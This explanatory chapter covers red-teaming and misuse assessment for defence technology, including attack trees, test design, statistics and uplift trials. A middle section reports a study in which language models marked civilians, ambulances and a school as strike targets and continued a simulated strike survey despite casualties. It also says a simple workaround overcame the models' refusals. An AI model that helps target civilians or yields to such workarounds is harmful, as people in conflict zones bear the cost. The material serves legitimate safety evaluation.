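Even a frank premortem draws on what its participants already know. The French armed forces ministry tried to get past this limit with science fiction. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the ministry's innovation agency and several other defence bodies decided in the summer of 2019 to set up Red Team Défense. The team had about ten novelists, scriptwriters and illustrators, advised by scientists. Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who worked on the programme from a Paris university and from the agency, explain that the ministry has to plan around long engineering cycles even though predictions often go wrong.

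The authors had almost complete freedom to imagine the worst threats to France and its interests between 2030 and 2060. The Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024*, the innovation agency's annual report, counts eight scenarios in three seasons, on subjects including piracy, genetics and the founding of new states. The team presented the last two in June 2023. One is about an implant that puts skills straight into people's brains. In the story, Université PSL explains, someone uses it to create a massive army.

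It is hard to say whether such stories work. *The French army's Red Team program* calls them "dysperformative", meaning that they should provoke soldiers into preventing what they describe. If nobody ever raises an army with implants, the story may have helped prevent it or may have been far-fetched. The Ministère des Armées says the scenarios gave its forecasters a basis for discussion and spread a spirit of innovation among decision-makers. It does not name a plan or purchase that changed, which is how the US Air Force red team measured its own success. Good stories can also mislead planners. Kardos and Dexter list the "simulation heuristic", the habit of thinking an event likely because it is easy to imagine. Novelists are skilled at making events easy to imagine, so planners should use their stories to find possibilities but not to rank them by likelihood.

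Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, objects to the French scenarios on political grounds. In one of the best known, citizens retreat into "safe spheres", closed virtual communities with their own versions of reality. Civilian institutions cannot cope, and the army dismantles the spheres and reunites the country. Sangar argues that such stories present the armed forces as the only institution able to hold society together, and so make it easier to accept soldiers in roles that a liberal constitution denies them. British and American defence bodies have also used fiction, but the French scenarios were publicized more, with illustrations, videos and a bestselling book of the first season. Sangar does not measure whether the scenarios changed readers' opinions of the army.

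The scenario also shows a gap in the authors' instructions, which asked for threats to France but not for harm that France might do. As a result, soldiers who break up citizens' online communities appear in the story as rescuers. Reviewers looking for misuse would have asked what law allowed this and what the people inside the spheres thought of it. The rescue company could commission a page of fiction from someone who has organised protests, written from the point of view of people on the ground.

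The Ministère des Armées' *DrOID 2023* (2023) marks the end of the exploratory phase of the Red Team Défense experiment. In October 2024 the ministry's procurement directorate announced a successor, RADAR, in the Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024). RADAR brings together people from the ministry, industry and civil society. They took one of the Red Team's scenarios, in which a bacterium destroys the world's plastic, and began working out the consequences for French industry and public health. They planned to present the results at the ministry's innovation forum in 2025.

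### Making the search routine

Other defence bodies have tried to make this kind of search a routine part of managing research. American agencies class it as ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications, or issues). The National Academies' framework, published in full in 2014, recommends five processes. An agency first screens every proposed project. It then looks more closely at those that raise concerns, asking how likely and how serious each problem is and whether it can be reduced. A manager may then stop the project, change it or let it go ahead. The agency also monitors all its projects for new problems, talks to the public where necessary, and periodically reviews the whole procedure to make sure it does not burden researchers unduly.

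The National Academies committee behind the framework had modest expectations for it. Its *Findings and Recommendations* concedes that people have a poor record of forecasting technology and that ethical problems are very hard to foresee when a project starts. It also warns that large organisations can turn well-meant policies into "bureaucratic checklists and mindless procedures". One of its examples is DARPA's own Policy Analysis Market, a plan to predict political events using a futures market. The public objected that this might give someone a reason to commit terrorism, and the project ended before researchers had explored a method that the committee thought promising.

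By July 2024 DARPA had its own standard procedure, which Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and the agency's first visiting scholar for ELSI, explained in an interview (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework*, 2024). While a programme is still taking shape, its staff meet Crootof or an outside expert. They first discuss issues that may arise during the research itself, such as rules on animal experiments. Then they assume that the technology succeeds completely, much as the rescue company's premortem does, and ask who will benefit, who could be harmed, who will feel threatened, who might want access and how an enemy might turn it against the United States. The meeting ends with recommendations, such as consulting the privacy office, changing the programme's measures of success or setting up a working group with people whom the technology will affect.

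Crootof's main evidence that this helps is an earlier programme in which DARPA planned to compare engineers who received ethical advice with engineers who did not. The engineers wanted all the advice because they considered it good engineering, so DARPA dropped the comparison. The contractor that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical goals. This is encouraging, but a well-run contractor may be better at both listening and building, and the dropped comparison would have tested this. Since the advice was so popular with engineers, it's also unlikely to have included advice not to build something.

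Crootof said the procedure would fail if people treated it as a worksheet to fill in once. One scholar cannot follow every programme, so the aim was to get managers and engineers to raise such questions themselves. When the interview by Frazier and colleagues appeared, DARPA was choosing Crootof's successor, who would start the following January.

Australia's defence scientists produced tools for project managers, including a checklist and a risk matrix, instead of creating a post. Devitt and colleagues based the tools on a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations. With the checklist, a manager describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators and the countermeasures against misuse. The manager also names an ethical framework, brings in experts and arranges testing. The risk matrix lists each activity with the ethical topic it addresses,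 the planned action, a timetable and the person responsible. For projects above a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor writes a fuller legal and ethical programme plan, which the defence department can also use in its legal review of a new weapon. Devitt and colleagues stress that their report is not official policy, and the tools were still under internal review when it appeared.

These tools can miss misuse in two ways. The matrix records the risk that an unaddressed issue poses to the project's objectives, so a use that ruins protesters' lives but doesn't endanger the project could score low. The report's discussion of misuse is mostly about outsiders who hijack a drone, corrupt its training data or exploit its code. It therefore covers the opposing army in the rescue company's table well, but hardly covers the city police.

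In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) gave the method its first formal trial, on a hypothetical command system. They imagined a deployable version of a research system that a single operator had used to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. They had one full-time post for three months. They read documents, interviewed experts, watched a demonstration and worked through twenty ethical topics. Where a risk looked serious, they wrote a short scenario for the designers to discuss. The seven scenarios covered subjects such as flawed data, conflicting information and an attack.

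Gaetjens and colleagues identified some problems without a working system. The imagined software monitors the operator's voice and eyes for signs of overload, and shows less information when it detects them. If an operator under strain makes a bad decision because the software held something back, it's unclear who should answer for it. The operator also chooses from a menu of ready-made "plays", and may see a better course of action that the menu does not offer. Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that the fastest or most accurate algorithm is not always the one that helps a decision-maker most. They recommended that the defence department develop policies on accountability, training and data.

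They found the method effective but laborious, and asked for a guidebook to each tool, a glossary and a quick rating from 1 to 3 to show which topics deserve the time. This verdict is not independent, because Devitt helped write both the method and the trial, and two of the trial's three authors were among the six experts interviewed. Nobody ran another method on the same system for comparison.

### Attack trees and forecasts

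None of these procedures estimates how likely a harmful use is. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), a reply by the think tank Institute for Progress to a DARPA request for comments, proposes adding forecasts. After wide consultation to identify the risks, staff would estimate the chance that an adversary misuses, steals or copies the technology within a set period, and the damage if that happens. Red teams and security experts would then review the figures and the reasoning. DARPA could give the job to a dedicated team, its existing technical council or programme managers, but the managers may feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion.

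An attack tree is one way to arrive at such a figure. Security specialists write an attacker's goal at the top of a page and the different routes to it underneath. They then break each route into steps small enough to estimate or block. The attacker needs only one route to reach the goal, but every step on that route must succeed.

Suppose that the rescue company's contracts with all its customers forbid the use of the detector against peaceful gatherings. That clause is the standard that makes tracking protesters misuse. The team draws this tree, with invented numbers:

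- **Goal:** within three years, police use the detector to track protesters.
  - **Route A, through the ministry:**
    - the ministry passes its copy to the police (0.5);
    - the police add software that links marks from picture to picture, so that each person leaves a path (0.9);
    - nobody notices and stops them (0.4).
  - **Route B, through a reseller:** the police buy a copy abroad and use it (0.10).

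Each number in route A is the chance of that step if the steps before it have happened, so the team can multiply them to get the chance of the whole route: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. The chance that route A does not happen is then 0.82, and for route B it is 0.90. If the routes are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.82 × 0.90, or about 0.74, so the chance that at least one happens is about 0.26.

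This result depends heavily on how the steps are connected. The team may have based the 0.4 on how often breaches of contract go unnoticed in general. But a ministry that quietly lends software to the police will probably also hide it, so the right figure given the first two steps may be 0.8. Route A then doubles to 0.36 and the total rises to about 0.42. If the team knows the general chance of each step but nothing about the connections, route A could be anywhere between 0 and 0.40. Connections between the routes matter much less here. The total is 0.18 if route B happens only when route A does, and 0.28 if the two never happen together.

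A missing branch can cause a larger error. The mountain rescuer on the team might point out that the police could ask the rescue service, which already has the detector, to fly it over a demonstration. The others had overlooked this route because they were thinking about the sale. If it has a chance of 0.30 and is independent of the other routes, the total becomes 1 − 0.82 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.48. The new route also changes the advice, because it stays open even if the company turns the ministry down. Overlooking a necessary step, by contrast, makes a route look too easy.

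The tree is more useful for comparing safeguards than for its total. With the original two routes, suppose the company issues licences that expire unless the customer passes an inspection, which cuts the last step of route A from 0.4 to 0.1. The total falls from 0.26 to about 0.14, whereas closing route B completely would only reduce it to 0.18. Inspections are therefore the better safeguard to add first, unless route A's true probability is below about 0.13.

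Estimates of how likely a technology is to be misused are hard to check afterwards. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out, and serious misuse of a new technology is too rare for that. One forecaster might put the chance of an incident at 1 per cent a year and another at 4 per cent. The chance of ten years without an incident is about 0.90 if the first is right and 0.66 if the second is. Ten years without an incident would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than 1.4 to 1, although the estimates differ by a factor of four. Some misuse also stays secret, so a decade with no known incidents may still have had some.

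The Institute for Progress accepts that data will sometimes be sparse, and suggests using expert judgement, simulations and comparisons with older technologies instead. It also wants most forecasts to resolve while the forecasters are still in their jobs. The rescue company's team could predict whether the ministry will ask for tracking software within six months, or whether another department will request a copy by the end of the year. The team could then correct the tree if it was wrong. But people who are good at such questions may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a government will turn on its own citizens in ten years' time.

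Nobody can quantify a use that nobody has thought of. DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) reports an example from Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director. She said the people who worked on ARPANET, the agency's forerunner of the internet, foresaw a great deal, including online games, but never imagined social media.

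## Testing a working system for misuse

The rescue company's attack tree was based on guesses about what police officers and software would do. Once the team has a working detector, a drone and some volunteers on a hillside, it can watch what happens instead of guessing, at least in the situations it thinks to stage.

Suppose the company has since added a safeguard. The software now shows marks only inside a search area that a dispatcher has registered, and leaves the rest of the picture blank. The team wants to know whether anyone can get around this restriction, and whether it prevents the uses that raised concern.

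### From the threat model to test cases

Each row of a threat model gives an actor and an aim. To make a test case out of it, the team describes a situation it can stage, decides what result would count as a failure, and names the standard behind that decision. Three invented cases for the detector might look like this:

| Actor and aim | Test | Failure | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| City police follow protesters | Fly over volunteers acting out a march, outside any registered area | The screen shows a mark | The contract's clause on peaceful gatherings |
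| Army unit finds people to attack | Show an officer pictures with wounded soldiers among fighting ones | The officer passes on a wounded soldier as a target | Law of armed conflict |
| Opposing army misdirects fire | Put dummies on the hillside | The officer passes on a dummy's position without a second source | The ministry's own requirements |

The team should write down what counts as a failure before it runs any tests. Otherwise, someone in sales can argue afterwards that one mark at the edge of the picture hardly counts. Each harmful case also needs a similar harmless one, such as a search for a lost child at a crowded village festival inside a registered area. Without it, a lock that blanks every crowd would pass the test even though it would be useless to rescuers.

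Testers can also draw cases from past incidents. IQT Labs is the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that looks for technology useful to American intelligence and security agencies. To review a language model called RoBERTa, IQT Labs searched a public database for earlier failures of language models and used them to build an ethical matrix, a table that matches the people a tool affects with the ways it may affect them.

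Records of past AI failures are more useful for anticipating accidents than misuse. In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley describe a collection of 169 failures that the press reported between 1988 and 2021, and 95 per cent of them were unintentional. They warn that the press covers only a fraction of all failures. People who misuse a system on purpose also have more reason to hide it, so the real share of deliberate harm may be higher.

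### Human and automated testers

A program can run the same test thousands of times with small changes. For the detector, it could vary the light, the height of the drone and the angle of the camera. For a language model, a second model can write many variations on a request. Majumdar and colleagues think that a large part of what is now called AI red teaming could be structured and automated like this, but that the rest needs people who question everyone else's assumptions.

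Automating these tests usually means running them in simulation. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* gave models tasks with a real drone, such as navigating between rooms, and then rebuilt each task in software so that the models could repeat it many times without anyone setting up the drone again. However, a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include.

In-Q-Tel's review of SkyScan, a system that photographs passing aircraft and labels the pictures using radio signals the aircraft broadcast, shows how human expertise can help testers find attacks. IQT Labs reports that the reviewers designed and carried out ten attacks on the system, some of which combined weaknesses in the hardware and the software. Brennen writes in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that the combined attacks were possible only because one member of the team knew hardware well. It makes sense for people to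 look for new kinds of failure and for a program to measure how often each one happens.

### The model alone, or everything around it

The cheapest test is to send inputs to the model and examine its outputs. This is easy to repeat and allows fair comparisons between models. But customers always use a model as part of a larger system, which includes a screen, a network, an operator, and somebody who gives the operator orders. Any of these can turn a harmless output into a harmful act or keep a harmful output from causing harm.

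In-Q-Tel's three reviews, which ran from June 2021 to January 2023, examined each tool's ethics, bias, security and user experience. The reviewers took their standard from an ethics framework that the US intelligence agencies had published in 2020. The framework was too long to answer in full in the three months they gave the first review, so they chose four of its sections. As Brennen points out, it also doesn't explain how to test a model for bias or how much bias should count as a serious risk, so the reviewers had to decide these things themselves.

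The first tool, FakeFinder, combined six models that had done well in public competitions to spot deepfakes, videos that AI has altered. Brennen and Ashley believe that every fake in the training data for the main competition was a face swap, in which one person's face appears on another's body. Users could not have learned this from FakeFinder's screen or documentation, so an analyst who got a "real" verdict on another kind of fake would have trusted it without good reason. Labelling the tool a "face-swap detector" would have prevented this mistake. The reviewers also found that one of the six models wrongly flagged videos of East Asian faces at more than six times the rate for White faces. A fault in the surrounding software could have given an outsider control of the whole tool.

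With RoBERTa, the most serious security problem was again outside the model. The reviewers found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program that analysts might use to open the model, and the flaw could expose hidden files. They also reviewed the model for a particular job, in which an analyst uses it to pick out the names of people and organisations in a mass of text. They needed a specific job like this to discuss the consequences of missing a name.

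In-Q-Tel had built FakeFinder and SkyScan itself, so these reviews were not independent. The unflattering findings suggest that the reviewers were candid anyway, but they mostly found flaws and failures in honest use. Making an aircraft-spotting system more secure would also help an agency that wanted to misuse it.

Testing a whole system can also reveal fewer failures than testing its model alone. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) treats a language model in charge of a drone as an "untrustworthy commander", because its output varies and people can manipulate it. Every command therefore passes through fixed checks that the model cannot alter. In 62 trials a model ordered the aircraft across a forbidden boundary, and the check refused the order each time. A test of the model alone would have recorded 62 failures where the system test recorded none. However, the check uses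 only the aircraft's position, so it would not stop the drone from following a protester inside the boundary.

Adding a human is a less reliable safeguard than adding a boundary. Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. The difference is often one person, who is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. A red team can test for this by giving real officers the time they would have in the field, mixing false marks with true ones, and counting how many of the false ones the officers catch.

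### SABER: attacking machines in the field

DARPA is trying to run whole-system tests on military vehicles. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build an AI red team as a model for the Pentagon. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the AI model. Those demonstrations give little idea of what an enemy could do on a battlefield. The security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to the programme page, DARPA's *SABER*.

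Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also tamper with the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry the data. SABER's red team may therefore combine physical objects, electronic warfare and hacking, and it has to consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency will vary how much the red team knows about a system to see how much difference access makes. Few red teams measure this, although they often argue about it with their sponsors.

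The plan allots four of its 24 months to preparation, nine to exercises with self-driving ground vehicles, about nine to drones, and the short remainder to writing up. The contracts came in 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* reproduces notice of a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin in February, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports one of $3.9 million to BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the plan started in February, the ground vehicle exercises will last until about March 2027, and DARPA is unlikely to report on drones before the middle of that year.

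Like the Australian tools for project managers, SABER deals with outside attackers and hardly touches misuse by a system's owner.

### Grading the results

Ideally, two people decide separately which outputs count as failures, without knowing which version of the system produced them. Where they disagree, the standard was probably vague. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) shows how a team can turn a legal norm into measurements. It scores language models on how often they choose civilian targets and how often they choose dual-use ones, and reports both the average and the maximum civilian harm they tolerate. The maximum matters because a low average can hide a single very harmful decision.

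Large test runs need an automatic grader, and even a fairly good one can give misleading results when failures are rare. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader catches 80 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 16 harmful outputs and 49 harmless ones. The team would report a failure rate of 6.5 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and about three-quarters of the flagged outputs would be harmless. People should therefore check a sample of the flagged outputs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

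### The Vals AI study

In November 2026 the American evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov. It tests how readily 14 general-purpose models help find targets. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

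For the first of three settings, Jaff and Ozerov built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it to imitate observer drones, bombers and drones that crash into their targets. An image model then added terrain details, interference and the lettering of a drone's display (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов*). The models being tested had to mark the visible military targets.

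Every model marked at least one target in some trials. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the share of such trials at 71 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures count any target, including tanks and fighting soldiers, so they measure willingness to mark targets, not error. But the models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports that they also marked medics and journalists.

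The second setting was a long survey flight. A model reported whether it could see a person below, a simulated strike followed each positive report, and the next image showed the destruction and the dead. In one version the model also chose where the drone went next. Most models carried on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning text that the scene seemed to contain casualties, then added "that's fine, just report". In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and an image of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. Claude Opus 5.5 had been one of the readiest to mark targets in the first setting, but it did better here. In one scenario it refused to continue in about 90 per cent of runs, though Antipov describes a run in which it stopped only after eight strikes. The victims included children and a surrendering soldier.

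For the third setting, Jaff and Ozerov used real satellite images of Minab in Iran from 2024 and 2025. A primary school there stands beside a military complex, and an American strike hit it in February 2026. A fence had separated the two for years, and the sharper images showed children on a playground. The testers ran 32 trials for each model under ordinary conditions and 32 more with a simple workaround for refusals. The share of trials in which a model marked the school was as follows:

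| Model | Ordinary conditions | With the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in only 6 per cent of ordinary trials. NEWSru.co.il reports a similar change in how often the models would name any target on satellite images, from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 per cent with Opus 5.5. Developers can't assume that a safeguard that works in one model will work in the next.

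Vals AI writes that refusals were uncommon overall and easy to overcome, but results varied widely. GPT-6 Astra marked a target in few ordinary drone trials but in 92 per cent of them with the workaround. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models identified targets straight away. All the refusals came from the models themselves, and no classifier blocked a request. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had mentioned a new classifier among the company's safeguards. Perhaps it screens for other requests, such as help with building weapons. Anthropic replied that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was working on changes to its models that cover drones.

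Jaff and Ozerov say they did not assess how accurately the models pick out targets, whether the results comply with the law of armed conflict, or how the models would perform in real American military workflows. They never asked a model to decide on a strike. They think general-purpose models are currently too slow to guide live attacks and too large to run on a drone's computer. Their more immediate worry is that someone could use the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage and train a smaller targeting system on it.

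This test covered models and their providers' safeguards, without an operator, a commander or a weapon. It shows that the safeguards were weak against a mild effort. It can't show how many more people would die, which depends partly on how much the models add to what an attacker could already do. It also can't settle whether helping to mark a real military target is misuse. The school result is the hardest to dismiss, but it concerns a single site. The models marked that site in 22 of 32 trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

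### What a clean result is worth

Three of the models in the table never marked the school under ordinary conditions. To see how high their failure rate could still be, suppose that a system fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. For small *p*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

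If a system has no failures in 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. If customers use the system a million times, that bound still allows 10,000 failures. The team would need about 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one in ten thousand. The 62 orders that the boundary check refused give a bound of about 5 per cent, but engineers can also read the code of a fixed check, which is often better evidence than more trials. For the OpenAI models, 32 clean trials give a bound of about 9 per cent.

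If each of an attacker's attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 attempts it is 95 per cent. A team could therefore miss a weakness in 300 tests that an attacker who makes as many attempts will probably find.

This is a reason to limit attempts as well as to strengthen the model. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that the provider notices 5 per cent (an invented figure) of failed attempts and closes the account each time. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. The attacker may, however, open another account.

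Neither the 1 per cent nor the 63 per cent holds when an adversary picks the inputs. The 1 per cent bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of later uses, but an adversary searches for the unusual input that makes the system fail. For the OpenAI models the bound was 9 per cent, and a simple change of conditions raised the real rate to between 28 and 41 per cent. The 63 per cent figure assumes that repeated attempts are independent. If a system always blocks a certain request, repeating it 100 times achieves nothing. If the attacker learns from each failure, the fifth attempt may succeed, and the same method may then work every time for the attacker and anyone they tell.

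DARPA engineers spent days training a robot to detect people, and then a group of Marines had to try to touch it without being detected. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* takes the story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Rude Vulture quotes the organiser as saying that eight Marines tried and the robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two walked up under a cardboard box. A success rate measured on people walking normally would not have shown how well the robot could detect people trying to evade it.

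### Fixing the lock and testing it again

The rescue company's team begins with 300 flights outside the registered search areas, on ordinary days and over ordinary ground (all the numbers here are invented). The lock blocks every mark, so the team can put the failure rate for flights like these below about 1 per cent. The former targeting officer then asks what happens where the satellite signal is poor and the drone cannot determine its position reliably. Marks appear in six of 20 such flights. An officer who knew this would choose those places, so the lock would fail on about 30 per cent of that officer's flights.

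The engineers change the software so that it shows nothing when the drone's position is uncertain. The team repeats the 20 flights and sees no marks. If the change had done nothing, the chance of a clean run would have been less than one in a thousand, so the fix clearly has some effect. But after only 20 clean flights, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent (the short formula, which is less exact for small numbers, gives 15). The team needs about 300 flights under these conditions before it can make the claim it made for ordinary ones. It should also keep some of the test sites secret from the engineers, who might otherwise repair the lock only for the valleys on the list.

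Majumdar and colleagues advise checking whether a fix creates new problems, and this one does. Satellite signals are poor in narrow valleys, where people tend to get lost. In the winter trial, the detector found 95 of 100 adults. With the fix it finds 81, because the screen stays blank over the other 14. The team reports this loss alongside the improvement in the lock so that whoever decides whether to keep the fix can weigh both.

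The last test does not need a drone. A member of the team telephones ten of the rescue service's dispatchers, pretends to be a police officer, and asks them to register the city's main square as a search area on the day of a demonstration. Four agree. Once the square is registered, the lock works as its designers intended and the police get their marks, so the engineers have nothing to repair. Thousands more flights would not have revealed this problem. The rescue service could require a second dispatcher to confirm any search area in a town, but the team would then have to test that safeguard by telephoning the second dispatcher too.

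## Measuring how much help a technology gives an attacker

The telephone test showed that the police could get marks from the detector, but not how much the marks would help them. Officers who want to follow a protester home already have street cameras and colleagues in plain clothes, and may usually manage without a drone. The detector's capability is what it can do, while its uplift is the difference it makes to what a particular person can do. A red team that measures only capability may blame the detector for things the police could have done anyway.

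### Two groups and a subtraction

The simplest measure of uplift is the success rate with the technology minus the success rate without it. To measure both, testers split people at random into two groups, give one group the technology and set both the same task. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a very small example. Eight of the company's staff, none of them a robotics expert, formed two teams, and each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. But the study compared only two teams, and the organisers eventually gave the slower one a hint.

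In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later gave the work to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher present only to plug in the laptop, enter the first instruction and approve the model's steps. The model did four tasks in under ten minutes that had taken the assisted team three hours. This result measures the model's capability and suggests that a person using it would gain far more than the staff had, but Ilie and colleagues did not repeat the trial with people.

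Suppose the rescue company's team wants to measure how much the detector would help the landowner's guards in its threat model, who already own a shop-bought drone. The team recruits 80 people with no search experience and gives each an hour to find a volunteer hidden on a hillside. Forty have the detector and forty watch the plain picture. Twelve succeed with the detector (30 per cent) and six without it (15 per cent), so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points (invented numbers).

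With groups this small, chance alone could produce much of that gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 9.2 points. A 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the result, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −3 to 33 points. The detector might slightly lower the guards' chances or might triple them, so the team can't tell from this trial whether it helps. If the true rates are 30 and 15 per cent, the team would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of an interval that excludes zero.

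The company's head of sales could describe the same result as a gain of 15 percentage points, and an opponent of the sale could say the detector doubles the guards' success. Both are correct, but ratios can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is a fourfold increase but a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. To estimate the extra harm, the team needs the gain in percentage points, the number of people who will try and the damage each success does.

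All of these vary with the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and equally well-equipped groups may gain relatively less, because they can already do so much. A modest improvement may still matter more to them than a large one would to an amateur, because they have the specialists and equipment to use it. Insiders are a separate problem, because they can get past the checks that other safeguards depend on. A single uplift figure for "an attacker" therefore means little, and the rescue company's team would need a figure for each row of its threat model.

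Readers also need to check what a report means by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations define it in contradictory ways. RAND counts any improvement that AI brings to human performance, while Britain's AI Safety Institute used the word with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which is a change in the model's capability.

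### What 153 novices could do

Some of the most careful uplift trials are in biology, because developers worry that a chatbot might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet.

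Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but its members lost some confidence in the models over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −10 to 7 percentage points, which excludes a gain as large as the one in the invented drone trial. But the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled a very small chance of success. An increase like that could matter a great deal if ten thousand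 people tried, though hardly at all if only ten did.

Novices gained far more on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials from 2023 to 2026, whose results range from no significant uplift to this fourfold figure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly, because some studies score written answers and others score laboratory work.

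The laboratory result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that required no laboratory skill. Bad advice may therefore explain part of the result, which some people had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill that no chatbot could supply. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

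Repeating the trial for every new model is hardly practical. According to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that helped to run it, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR's answer is to hold large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This makes sense only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

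### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which develops American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. A third joined them the next year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "Nth" country that would get the bomb next. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but not classified information. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track.

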